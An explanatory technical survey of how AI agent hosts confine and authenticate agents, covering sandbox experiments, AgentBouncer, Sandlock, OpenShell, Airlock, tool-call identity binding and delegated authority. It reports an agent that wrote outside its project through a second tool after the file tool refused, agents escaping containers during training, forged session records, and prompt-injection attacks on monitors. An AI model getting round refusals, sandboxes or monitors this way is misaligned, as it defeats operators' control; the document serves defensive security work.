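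Most of these verdicts are based on reading documents. The researchers tested 25 mechanisms. Sixteen behaved as predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two were reclassified from missing to degraded. The count also gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing separation of privileges, so it is more useful as a list of places to look than as a measure of danger.

The thirteen experiments are firmer evidence. Each run used a fresh container (a closed environment that shares the computer's kernel) without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued tool calls directly, which showed whether the host would stop an action regardless of what a model decided. In others, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions, with five runs in each setting. Five results out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, so Li and colleagues report only that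 they saw no exceptions.

In its most permissive mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but another tool could make the same write. In five runs with a real model, the file was written every time, four times after the file tool had refused. The model was trying to finish its task, and no attacker was involved. The developers had assumed that the agent would change files only through the file tool. The fix is to apply the limit to the agent's process, so that it also covers everything the agent starts. Network checks had the same gap, since the built-in tools for fetching web pages checked the destination but a general command could reach it unchecked. These results describe the products at their least restricted. In their ordinary modes, Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox (limits that the kernel enforces on a process) and Claude Code asks for approval.

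Li and colleagues also tested saved sessions. When a user resumes a session, all three programs load the stored transcript without verifying who wrote it. In eight of eight runs for each program, a forged record in the right format reached the model as a message from the user. Loading the file unchecked would be safe if only the programs could write to it, but the agent's tools can too. The fix is to store the transcript where the agent cannot access it and to verify it on loading. Forging a record requires write access to the user's files, so Li and colleagues do not regard this as an exploit in itself. It still matters a good deal for a host that enforces totals. If the shop calculated the day's refunds from a transcript that the payments agent could edit, the agent could exceed the $1,000 limit by changing the transcript.

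The programs can also start sub-agents, which are agents that take on part of a task. In all 45 runs across the three programs and their permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. A sub-agent may not need all of its parent's permissions, so a host could grant it fewer. Claude Code also reported that it had stopped a background task when the process was still running, because the task's identifier referred to a wrapper and not to the process inside. An identifier that covers a process and all its descendants would fix this.

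Two of the products use a second model to judge risky actions. Li and colleagues fed these monitors broken, empty and missing replies, and in all ten combinations the monitor blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional policy check in Gemini CLI that did the opposite, allowing a call when the model's verdict was missing or unreadable. The monitors that blocked the actions have another weakness, because the agent writes some of the text they read. The experiments did not include attempts to mislead the monitors, so these results don't show how easily that would work.

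The same arrangement appears outside coding agents. In all four OpenClaw-type agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text. A fault in handling an email could therefore disable the file access check.

### AgentBouncer: asking what a system call is for

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks at the operating-system boundary and tries to recover the missing purpose. Its opening example is a tool described as checking a software patch. The tool checks the patch correctly but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. The dispatcher receives only a harmless call and a harmless result, while the deletion appears as a separate request at the operating-system boundary.

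The kernel holds each relevant system call and passes it to AgentBouncer as an operation, a resource and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. AgentBouncer then works through these steps:

1. If its model has already decided on the same request during this task, it reuses the decision.
2. If a fixed profile covers the request, it follows the profile. The default profile has 60 entries, all of them permissions for routine matters such as loading shared program libraries.
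3. If the model has approved everything below a certain folder or web address, and the request falls there, it allows the request.
4. Otherwise it asks the model whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe.

Along with each request, the model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call. It must refuse any unsafe request, even a necessary one. The less necessary a request appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe before allowing it. A refused operation fails with an ordinary permission error, which many programs can handle, so the tool often continues working.

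Installing a software package and sending data to an attacker both appear to the kernel as a connection to some address on the same port. AgentBouncer therefore also forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests and shows the model the full address and content. In one test, the model usually allowed a program to read a configuration file, because reading it was harmless, but refused every attempt to send the contents to an unrelated server.

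Joos and Pradel tested the system on 340 attacks, trying each of 85 harmful goals by four routes: text injected into the task, a malicious tool, a harmful script already on the machine, and harmful code in the project itself. During the attacks, the agent was working on real programming problems from a public benchmark. The table includes four of the other defences they ran and has a separate column for attacks hidden in a malicious tool. Both attack columns show the share of attacks that succeeded.

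| Defence | What it examines | All attacks | Attacks in a dishonest tool | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.8% | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 100% | 67.1% |
| Llama Guard | Tool calls, with a classifier | 11.5% | 12.9% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they occur | 33.8% | 50.6% | 76.5% |
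| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they occur | 10.6% | 7.1% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | System calls, fixed profile only | 0% | 0% | 8.2% |

The column for dishonest tools shows the effect of position most clearly. Fixed rules and plans at the dispatcher stopped almost none of these attacks, because nothing in the call was suspicious. Llama Guard stopped most of them, but only by refusing so many calls that the agent rarely made progress. AgentSentinel monitors what programs do, but it kills the process only after the event, and in 24 cases all the harm had already occurred. Joos and Pradel had to adapt AgentSpec and Drift to an agent with a free command line, so those two may do better in the settings their developers intended.

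The last row resembles the result for Kairos in its strict setting. Fixed rules stopped every attack, and the model let the agent do its job. Using the model raised the average task time from 60 to 108 seconds and added $0.0036 to the cost. The overhead would be far larger without the earlier steps, which leave the model only about eight of the roughly 28,000 requests a task generates. Joos and Pradel estimate that if every request reached the model, the decisions for one task would take more than 25 hours.

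Most of the 36 successful attacks consisted of operations that look harmless individually, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. The model also isn't shown the text a program writes to a file, so it had trouble judging additions to a file of start-up commands, which users also edit for ordinary reasons. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model that text.

A deliberately hostile agent would be a harder test. Their threat model treats the agent as fallible and open to manipulation but not malicious. The agent itself writes the explanation that the judging model reads. Attacks that also injected text into the task succeeded about twice as often as the rest (14.1 per cent against 7.1), although mostly in cases where the harm was unclear.

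### Sandlock: fixed rules in the kernel

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) uses Linux kernel features, rather than a model, to confine each command an agent runs. These features need no administrator rights. One of them, Landlock, limits which files and network ports a process can use. Another, seccomp, blocks chosen system calls or hands them to a separate program for a decision.

Sandlock enforces each limit at the earliest point where the decision can be made soundly. The shop knows in advance that a note-sorting script needs one folder and no network, so Sandlock gives those limits to the kernel before the script starts. Sandlock's supervisor, a small program outside the sandbox, handles only the decisions that depend on run-time values, such as the address a program is about to contact. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

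The gap between check and use that affects tool calls also affects the supervisor. A program can change an address in its memory after the supervisor reads it but before the kernel acts on it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection itself. It also looks up each permitted host name only once, at the start, so that a later DNS change can't redirect the connection.

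On the researchers' workstation, a confined command started in about 6 milliseconds, of which Sandlock added about 5. Their comparison gives roughly 300 milliseconds for a Docker container that runs without administrator rights and 100 for a small virtual machine. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. For thirty of them, the difference is

```
30 × 300 ms = 9 seconds       (Docker)
30 ×   6 ms = 0.18 seconds    (Sandlock)
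```

Redis, a widely used database, ran at its normal speed inside Sandlock, but speed doesn't indicate how well the rules would hold against a determined attacker. Sandlock's threat model assumes that the kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the program that runs the agent can be trusted, and it excludes kernel faults.

Like any monitor at this boundary, the sandbox has a limited view. It can restrict web requests by method, host and path, but it can do this for encrypted traffic only if the confined program accepts the sandbox's certificate. Otherwise, the shop could allow or block all requests to the payment provider, but could not allow lookups while blocking refunds. Wang and Zheng also let the host inspect a program's name and arguments before it starts. They warn that this cannot contain hostile code, which can rename or rewrite a program. But inspection can show the host that a task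 has moved from setup to running untrusted code, and the host can then tighten file and network limits for the rest of the run.

Sandlock can split work into stages with different limits. One stage might open email attachments without network access, while a later stage with network access receives only the order numbers the first one extracted. Misleading text in an attachment could still produce a false order number, but a script in the first stage could not send the shop's files anywhere.

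### OpenShell: a supervisor outside the sandbox

OpenShell, NVIDIA's open-source runtime for agents, divides confinement among several programs. NVIDIA says the aim is to enforce policy outside the agent's process, where the model's output cannot influence it. The limits on files and networks still apply when the agent runs code it has generated or starts other programs.

The user interacts only with a gateway, which receives the policies and credentials and starts a supervisor for each agent. The agent runs in a sandbox as the child of a broker, a small unprivileged process. When the agent or one of its scripts tries to open a connection, the broker traps the system call and forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination against the policy, opens the real connection and relays the data. The broker also uses Landlock to restrict file access.

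The agent might take control of the broker, because the broker sits next to it. An outer barrier therefore blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. A compromised broker could forge requests, but the supervisor would still check each one against the policy.

The supervisor's position has changed between versions. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor inside every sandbox workload. The more recent layout, which Airlock describes and builds on, puts the sandbox and its supervisor in separate runtimes, such as two containers. An operator who relies on this separation should check which layout is installed. Even in the newer layout, if the runtimes are containers, they share a kernel, so an agent that took over the kernel could also reach the supervisor.

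### Airlock: a separate machine for the supervisor

Airlock is meant to withstand an agent that has taken over its kernel. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of agents escaping from both containers and virtual machines, including OpenAI's October 2026 account of escapes during training. Given these reports, Li and colleagues seem generous in rating host sandboxes as fully meeting all three of Anderson's requirements.

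Airlock runs the agent and the supervisor in two separate confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the operating system of the underlying computer. The agent's machine contains the sandbox, the broker and the agent's tools. The second machine contains the gateway, the supervisor, the policies and the credentials. The agent's machine has no working disk or network connection of its own. It has one device for files and one for connections, and the second machine operates both. Firmware, the low-level software that controls the processor, ensures that the two machines share memory only with each other and that neither can change this later. Kairos also puts its monitor outside the agent's virtual machine, but unlike Airlock, it trusts the underlying computer.

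If the inbox agent takes full control of its machine, including the kernel, it can disable the broker and the Landlock limits and send any message through the two devices. The supervisor still treats each message as an untrusted request.

If the processor, the firmware and the second machine work correctly, Abdollahi and colleagues claim four guarantees:

- File and network requests remain subject to the policy after the agent has taken over its own machine.
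- The agent cannot directly read credentials that stay in the second machine.
- The computer underneath cannot read or alter the traffic between the two machines, or impersonate either of them.
- The agent cannot prevent or change entries in the audit log, and if the second machine later falls as well, earlier entries survive.

For the last guarantee, the second machine sends its records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger confirms the record, since nobody can undo a connection. It doesn't wait for confirmation of file operations, so an attacker who took over the second machine could erase the last few seconds of file records.

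Airlock's exclusions are just as important for the shop. It does not cover physical attacks, faults in the processor or firmware, or an agent that only blocks its own work. It leaves some covert channels open. It also does not cover misuse of a remote service that the policy permits, such as a $180 refund to the wrong account.

Airlock is a prototype on a development board, a small computer for engineers. No commercial processor with the necessary Arm security features was available, so the researchers used software that imitates them and call their results a best-effort approximation. They compared Airlock with OpenShell running entirely inside one confidential machine:

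| Measurement | One machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip of a 256-kilobyte message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Local processing per agent task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Whole agent task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Whole agent task, with the outside ledger | not measured | 95.0 s |

Short messages travel slightly faster than before, but the rate for bulk data falls by 51 to 70 per cent. Most file operations slow down by no more than 14 per cent. The exception is a program that insists on saving every small write to disk before continuing, for which the typical delay is 2.5 times as long. The user notices little of this, because the agent spends over 70 per cent of its time waiting for the model. Most of the ledger's cost comes from new connections, each of which waits about 0.26 seconds:

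```
14.6 connections per task × 0.259 s ≈ 3.8 s
```

The task figures are averages over six runs of 12 tasks, and the researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. Because the comparison also ran in a confidential machine, the figures exclude any overhead such a machine adds over an ordinary one.

### Whether the host becomes the target

Every protection described here adds software that has to work correctly, and much of it reads data that an attacker may have shaped. A host with parsers, proxies and add-ons has many places where faults can occur. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 vulnerabilities listed in the public register for OpenClaw, a popular host, since its release in November 2025. Five are critical and 41 are of high severity. An agent that finds such a fault can bypass a correct policy.

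The usual reply is that the part that decides can stay small even if the host is large. Sandlock is about 7,000 lines of code, and the component of Airlock that decides on file requests is 552 lines. People can read that much code, as Anderson wanted, and may also be able to prove it correct. *Tether* presents a verified policy engine for agents, and Li and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness, as a sign that Anderson's third requirement can be met.

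The reply is sound for the decision itself, but a decision also depends on its input. If the host looks up the wrong account for order 5512, a verified engine will correctly approve the wrong refund. In Airlock, the 552 lines receive their requests from a file server of 2,201 lines, which must handle whatever the agent's machine sends. The second machine also has a full Linux kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues say they aim for a small trusted computing base, and the interface the agent can reach is narrow, but the amount of software that must work correctly is still large by Anderson's standard.

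The strength of the objection depends mainly on what else runs with the checker's privileges. It applies fully to a host like OpenClaw, where everything runs with the same privileges. It is weaker where the add-ons and the agent's scripts run in a sandbox and the supervisor accepts only a few kinds of request from them. The supervisor must still be built carefully, but a fault elsewhere no longer disables it.

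For the shop, this suggests two checks. The first is in the operating system, which blocks connections to the payment provider from inside the sandboxes. When the inbox agent's script tries to connect, it gets a permission error, and the monitor needs no refund-specific logic to produce it. Only the code behind `issue_refund`, which runs in the host outside both agents' sandboxes, can reach the provider, so every refund has to pass through the dispatcher. The second check happens there, where the host can compare the account with the order and the caller with its grant. If the two agents shared a sandbox and a channel, however, the host couldn't reliably tell which of them had made the call.

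## Why a tool call is authenticated when the host knows the caller

Web services usually identify a caller by a secret, such as a password or a key for signing requests. An agent that works through a host needs no such secret, because the host started the agent and receives its output directly.

Identity binding means that the host attaches the caller's identity to each call from facts the host controls, and never from anything the agent writes. It does this by keeping a table of channels. A channel is a path for messages, such as a pipe between two programs on one machine. The host adds an entry when it starts an agent and looks the entry up whenever a message arrives:

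```
start(agent):
    channel        = new channel, open only to the host and this agent
    owner[channel] = agent            # in memory the agent cannot reach
    run agent with channel

on message from channel:
    caller = owner[channel]
    call   = parse(message)
    drop any field of call in which the agent names itself
    # then resolve, decide and execute, with this caller
```

The channel depends on where the agent runs. The simplest agent is a loop inside the host, with the model on a provider's server. The host sends the provider one agent's conversation and gets a reply to that request, so the reply belongs to that agent. If the agent is a separate program, the host starts it and connects to it by a pipe or a Unix socket (a connection that never leaves the machine), and the kernel delivers what the program writes. Similarly, a text editor doesn't log in to the kernel each time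 it opens a file, because the kernel already has a record of whose process it is.

### The four premises

The argument that this authenticates a tool call has four premises:

1. Calls reach the tool only through the host.
2. Each agent writes to a channel that the host created and that no one else can write to.
3. The host takes the identity from the channel and ignores any name in the text.
4. The tool accepts calls only from the host.

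Therefore the tool can tell which agent called, and the agent needs no password or signature of its own.

Suppose the code behind `issue_refund` receives a call labelled "payments agent". The tool accepts calls only from the host, so the host attached the label. The host labels each call solely by the channel it arrived on, so this call arrived on the payments agent's channel. Only the payments agent can write to that channel, so it wrote the call.

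That chain doesn't use the first premise, which is needed to rule out refunds made without the tool. The other three premises make the label correct on every call the tool receives, but an agent might also issue a refund another way, for example with a script that contacts the payment provider, and that refund would have no label. Whether the first premise holds depends mostly on how the operator has configured the tools and the network.

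The host can identify the agent by its private channel, without a secret, so giving the agent a password would add nothing. It could also do harm, because the password would have to be somewhere the model or its scripts could read it, and a misleading email might then get the model to disclose it.

Authentication establishes which agent wrote the call, but not why. If an agent is tricked into requesting a refund (a confused deputy), the call still reaches the tool labeled with the correct agent.

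### "I am the payments agent"

Suppose the inbox agent, misled by an email or for some other reason, writes "I am the payments agent" and follows it with this call:

```
{
  "id":    "call_0419",
  "name":  "issue_refund",
  "input": { "order": "5512", "amount": 180, "agent": "payments" }
}
```

The host drops the `agent` field and looks up the channel, which belongs to the inbox agent. It then refuses the call because that agent has no grant for it, just as it did without the claim. Even if the inbox agent copied a genuine call from the payments agent character for character, the lookup would still return "inbox agent", because the lookup doesn't use the message. The host may still want to log the claim, since an honest agent has little reason to make it.

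### Agents that share a channel

The second premise fails if two agents can write to the same channel. Many programs run several agents in one process. The host's code keeps their conversations apart, which is enough while the agents only produce text. But once they can run scripts inside that process, nothing in it stops one agent's script from reaching another agent's channel. The developer has wrongly assumed that two agents with different names are two callers. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) lists this failure as wrong-actor confusion on the same host, in which the receiver identifies the machine correctly but credits the request to the wrong agent on it.

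The fix is to run each agent's scripts in a separate process or sandbox with its own channel. If the operator can't do that, the host should treat the agents as one principal with only the permissions they all share. The shop's two agents have no permissions in common, so that principal could do nothing, which is why these agents should not share a process.

Two agents can also share a session, when one model writes for both in a single conversation. Then only the text indicates which agent wrote a given call, so the host can't tell the agents apart unless it gives each one a separate conversation.

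A milder version of the problem occurs when a sub-agent writes on its parent's channel. The host labels the sub-agent's calls with the parent's name, so the sub-agent can use all of the parent's grants, and the log records its actions under the parent's name. To fix this, the parent asks the host for a sub-agent, and the host creates the new channel and records which agent made the request. If the parent created the channel, it could keep access to it and write in the sub-agent's name.

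The same applies to agents that identify themselves with cryptographic keys. Okutomi notes that a sub-agent's creator may retain access to its private key, and that proving the sub-agent holds the key cannot rule this out. When it matters whether the sub-agent alone has access, the draft requires separate evidence of how the key is protected.

An operator may also leave the sub-agent on the parent's channel and hold the parent responsible for both. That seems reasonable if the two use the same tools and read the same material. It defeats the sub-agent's purpose if the parent created it to open attachments that the parent should not read.

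### Names in the text of a call

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because calls can carry identities in several forms. The simplest is in the Model Context Protocol, where a client (the part of the host that makes the connection) sends requests to a server (the program that offers the tools). Under the revision of 28 July 2026, clients should include their name and version in every request, in a field called `clientInfo`. The announcement of that revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes each request as carrying the "client identity", which a developer could easily take to mean that a server may rely on it.

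According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), senders report their own name and version, and the protocol does not verify them. This information is for display, logging and debugging, and servers should not use it for security decisions. The field is optional, and it describes a program, so both of the shop's agents would appear under the same name and version.

Developers also put identities into ordinary arguments. A tool for looking up orders might have a `user_id` field, which the model fills in. The model will enter whatever ID its context suggests, although the developer assumed it would always enter the current user's. If the field is meant to identify the caller, the host should remove it and supply the value from the channel. If it specifies whose orders to read, it identifies a resource and can stay as long as the host checks the caller's grant for that resource.

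A less obvious case is the handle, a reference to something the server has stored between calls, such as a shopping cart. The July revision removed the protocol's sessions, so a server that needs to keep data between calls now returns a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. According to the announcement, one advantage is that the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. But this also means the handle can end up anywhere the model's text goes.

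Suppose the shop's agents both use a server that stores draft letters, and a customer's email happens to quote the number of a draft that belongs to the payments agent. If the server accepts the number as proof of ownership, the inbox agent can now read or change that draft. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends that they store each item under the user and the handle together, and take the user from a verified credential. Applied to agents, the lookup works like this:

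```
stored by the payments agent:      payments:draft_88
requested by the inbox agent:      inbox:draft_88        → not found
```

The guide also recommends random handles that expire, which are harder to guess. They don't help once someone has the handle, but the combined lookup does.

### A call resumed from a saved record

A saved record can also contain an identity. Under the July revision, a server that needs to ask the user something during a call, such as whether to delete three files, no longer keeps the call open. It returns the question with a block of saved state, and the client later repeats the call with the answer and that state. Any copy of the server can then continue the work, but until then the client holds the record of the call's progress.

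Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes a server that resumes a deletion as if the user had confirmed it, although the user never saw the question. The server's developer had assumed that the state coming back would be the state that went out. To make sure of this, the server can attach a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given piece of data:

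```
state = { caller, tool, digest of arguments, next step, expiry, random number }
tag   = MAC( server's secret key, state )
```

When the call returns, the server recomputes the tag and rejects the record if anything has changed. It then identifies the caller of the new request and checks that it matches the caller named in the record. The server uses the recorded identity only for this comparison. If it relied on the record to identify the caller, an agent that obtained another agent's unaltered record could continue the call as that agent. The random number lets the server accept each record only once.

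The specification requires that the state be protected against alteration whenever it affects authorization, access to resources or the logic of the operation. It only recommends binding the state to the caller, according to Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*. That seems too weak for anything that moves money, because a valid tag shows that the server issued the record but not to whom.

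Liu's own system follows the recommendation. It also checks the caller's current grants again on resumption, as complete mediation requires.

A host that resumes an agent's session from a file should likewise create a new channel, identify the agent from that channel, and treat the file only as a record of past conversation. Okutomi has a similar rule for network connections. An accepted identity holds for one connection, and when a session moves to another connection, the receiver has to authenticate the session's state and bind it to the new connection.

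Liu tested two systems, a central runtime and a separately written gateway, on 18 scripted violations and 25 legitimate tasks. The violations included a second caller who presented the first caller's handle or saved state. Both systems stopped all 18 violations and completed all 25 tasks. But the tests assume that a trusted host identifies every caller correctly, and they exclude forged host identities and hostile code in the same process, so they don't show how either system would perform if the host misidentified a caller.

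### A tool that others can reach

The fourth premise fails when the tool accepts calls from programs other than the host. A tool server often runs as a separate program that listens on a network port of the same machine. Other programs on the machine, including scripts that the agents run, can often connect to that port too, and they can put any label on a call. The server's developer may miss this by assuming that only the host will connect to a local address.

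The Model Context Protocol's security guide lists several ways to restrict access to a local server. The host can start the server itself and communicate through the server's standard input and output, so that only the host has access to the server. The two can instead communicate through a Unix socket that the operating system opens only to certain accounts. If the server has to use ordinary web requests, it can require a token. The shop's sandboxes already block connections to the payment provider, and the same rule should also block the port `issue_refund` listens on.

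Even a private connection between host and server identifies only the host. Under the July revision, a client may send unrelated requests over one connection, and the server must not treat requests as related because they share a connection. If the shop uses one connection for both agents, the server cannot tell their calls apart without information from the host.

Two arrangements are reasonable. The host can make every decision itself, so that the server only has to recognise the host and carry out what it sends. Or the server can decide, in which case the host needs to identify each agent to the server separately. With a local server, the host can do this by running one copy of the server per agent and giving each copy a different credential when it starts. This fits the Model Context Protocol specification, under which local servers should take credentials from their environment. The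 specification advises against starting a new process for every conversation, but one process can serve all of an agent's conversations.

The first arrangement is simpler and suits an organization with two agents. The second is better when someone else runs the server and applies their own rules.

### Carrying the identity between machines

Local channels work because one kernel controls both ends. When the shop's host contacts the payment provider, no single system controls both ends, and the request crosses networks that neither side controls. The sender's network address identifies at best a machine, and often only a gateway that many machines share. Encryption keeps others from reading the request and normally proves the provider's identity to the shop, but it doesn't usually prove the shop's identity to the provider. The request must therefore contain something that only the right caller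 could have supplied.

| | Local channel per agent | Bearer token | Key with proof of possession |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receiver checks | Which channel the kernel delivered the message on | That the token is valid, current and meant for this receiver | The token, and a signature made with the matching private key |
| What an impostor needs | Control of the agent's process, the host or the kernel | A copy of the token | Use of the private key |
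| Works between machines | No | Yes | Yes |
| When to use it | The agent, host and tool run on one machine | Remote calls where a stolen token could do little before it expires | Remote calls that move money, or that pass through other parties' gateways and logs |

A bearer token is a string that gives access to anyone who presents it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases its rules for web connections on OAuth, the common web standard for giving a program limited access to an account. An authorization server issues the token, and the client sends it in a header of every request. The server must check that the token was issued for that server and reject any that was not. Authorization is optional in the protocol, so these rules apply only where an operator has chosen to use it.

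The agent still doesn't need to hold a credential. The host keeps the tokens, identifies the calling agent by its channel, and attaches that agent's token to the outgoing request, so the token never enters the model's context. If the shop logged in once and used the same token for both agents, the remote server would treat them as a single caller, even though the host had told them apart.

A server also must not forward the client's token to another service. If the shop's order server passed the client's token to the payment provider, the provider might wrongly assume that the order server had checked it, and the provider's logs could attribute the request to the wrong source. The order server must instead get a separate token for the provider. The provider then authenticates the order server and receives no information about the agent unless someone passes it along.

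A bearer token is weak because a copy works as well as the original. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes tokens from a client's storage or a server's logs can make requests that look legitimate. It recommends short-lived tokens, which limit the damage from a single theft but help much less against someone who can keep reading the log, because each new token will appear there too.

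Proof of possession removes most of the value of a copy. The method in Fett (2023), in *OAuth DPoP*, a published internet standard, works roughly as follows:

1. The host generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself.
2. The authorization server issues a token tied to the public key.
3. With each request, the host sends the token and a short statement that it has signed with the private key.
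4. The receiver checks the signature against the public key to which the token is tied.

Somebody who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature without the key. If the host left the key in the inbox agent's sandbox, any script there could sign with it, so the host should keep the key itself, as it does the tokens.

The Model Context Protocol's list of supported standards includes bearer tokens but no standard for proof of possession, though clients and servers may agree on their own methods. Two drafts propose more uniform methods. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) binds tokens to keys by signing web requests. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) extends key-bound tokens to other connections, including the Model Context Protocol. Neither is a finished standard,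 so for now an organization that wants key-bound tokens has to arrange them with each server's operator.

A host can make the wrong decision even when the token and the signature are both valid, if they belong to different interactions. Okutomi calls this context diversion. A signed grant shows what an agent may do but not that the agent is the one connected, and a signature tied to the connection shows only that the caller holds a key.

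Under Okutomi's draft, the receiver therefore accepts a caller only if the grant, the key, the connection and the receiver's own expectations all match the same interaction. The receiver treats anything the caller writes about itself, including its display name, as an observation to compare with those expectations. This applies the third premise between machines. The draft is one person's proposal with no official standing, but it is a useful checklist.

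### When the host is not trusted

Everything so far relies on the host. If the person who runs it attaches false labels, or passes off their own calls as an agent's, the tool cannot detect it. This isn't a problem for the shop, which runs its own host and would only be deceiving itself, but it matters to outsiders who have been told that an agent makes certain decisions, such as investors in a fund that an agent supposedly manages. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

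VET, short for Verifiable Execution Traces, treats the host as the main adversary. It starts from an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools and specifies, for each of them, how an outsider can verify its output. The agent's identifier is a digest of this document. VET then defines an authentic output by reference to a trace, the record of an agent's replies, tool calls and results:

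```
m is an authentic output of agent A  ⇔  some valid trace of A contains m,

as a reply or as the input to a tool
```

The host must supply a proof for each step of the trace. Grigor and colleagues show that if the proofs for the components are sound, the proof for the whole is also sound, but only against attackers that every component proof can withstand.

The proofs have to work with models that run on a provider's servers, where the host could alter a reply before passing it on. Grigor and colleagues therefore use Web Proofs, in which the host and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the provider, and neither can complete it alone. Only the host can read the messages, but the notary signs a commitment to them, a value that fixes their content without revealing it. The host can later disclose the reply while keeping its access key hidden, and anyone can check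 that the provider sent that reply.

A faster alternative sends the traffic through a relay inside a protected area of a processor. The relay handles the messages unencrypted, so Grigor and colleagues recommend it for public data such as market prices.

In their tests, a direct call to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 took 1.80 seconds on average and a call through the relay took 1.97. With a Web Proof, the first message took 2.46 seconds and the thirty-second took 6.61, because each message sends the whole conversation again. A full session of 32 messages took 136.1 seconds, which gives an average slowdown of

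```
136.1 s ÷ (32 × 1.80 s) ≈ 2.4
```

This agrees with their summary that the overhead is typically below threefold. The overhead is higher for faster models, and for the smallest model they tried, the thirty-second message took 7.9 times as long as a direct call. They also built a trading agent that took 5.8 seconds per decision with Web Proofs. That is acceptable for an occasional trade, but it would be a long wait for every order lookup in the shop.

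VET authenticates the outputs that the host chooses to show. The host can still delay outputs or selectively suppress them. For example, an operator could show an investor a genuine decision to buy but withhold a genuine decision to sell. The proofs also don't establish when an output was produced, so the operator can present an old one again. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim to have authenticated outputs and leave full independence from the host as a goal for later work.

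The scheme assumes that the model provider and the other services behave correctly, and that the notary follows the procedure and protects its signing key. It covers a single model that calls tools in sequence, but not agents that work in parallel or start sub-agents.

VET also defines identity differently, deriving an agent's identifier from a description of its design. Two payments agents with the same model, tools and verification methods would therefore have the same identifier. An outsider could verify that an agent of this design decided on a refund, but would still have to rely on the host's records to learn which of the two agents it was and whether that agent had a grant.

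## Whose authority a tool call carries

The inbox agent can't issue refunds, but it can write notes. It writes one saying that the customer on order 5512 wants $180 back, and it copies the account from the email into the note. The payments agent reads the note and calls `issue_refund` on its own channel. All four premises of identity binding hold, so the host labels the call correctly. The payments agent has a grant for refunds and $180 is within the $200 limit, so the host releases the call and the money goes to a stranger.

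Nobody with authority over the money asked for this refund. The customer who placed the order made no request, and the shop's owner set a general limit without knowing about this payment. The host identified the calling agent correctly but had no record of the person the agent was acting for.

Surapani and colleagues describe almost the same failure. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to summarise the invoices in an inbox where one message requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only, and the sub-agent pays. The payment service authenticates the caller, but nothing in the call shows that the request came from a stranger's message.

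### The authorities behind one call

A call can draw on authority from several principals:

- **The user's authority** covers what the person behind the task may request. A customer may request a refund on their own order.
- **The operator's authority** covers what the organisation running the agent permits. Here that is the shop, with its limits of $200 per refund and $1,000 per day.
- **The agent's own authority** consists of the grants stored under its name.
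- **Passed-on authority** is the part of a parent agent's authority that a sub-agent receives for its share of the work.

These can conflict. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may request something the operator prohibits, and an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. A call should therefore satisfy everyone whose authority it needs:

```
permitted(call)  ⇔  the user may request it
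                    and the operator allows it
                    and the agent has a grant for it
```

The shop's host checks only the last two conditions. *Agenra*, the permission language with one-use permits, requires each effect to appear on both a user's list and an application's list, and counts uses separately on each list. If the user permits two emails and the application permits one, the monitor blocks the second email.

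Surapani and colleagues also recommend keeping two separate records, one of who gave authority to whom and one of where content came from. An inbox belongs in both, because agents need permission to read it and strangers can write to it. The note to the payments agent belongs only in the record of content, because it gave the agent information, including a false account, but no authority.

Outside services also need to know which user an agent is acting for. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person has permitted. The user would log in, register the agent and issue it a delegation token containing this information. The proposal builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in. By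 checking for such a token, the payment provider could refuse a refund request that wasn't made on behalf of a customer or employee.

### The grant check

The `decide` step in the host's procedure looks for a stored grant that covers the call. For a principal *p*, an operation *o*, a resource *r* and a time *t*, the check is:

```
allowed(p, o, r, t)  ⇔  there is a grant g such that
                            g.principal = p
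                            g.operation = o
                            r is in g.resources
                            g.start ≤ t < g.end
                            nobody has revoked g by time t
```

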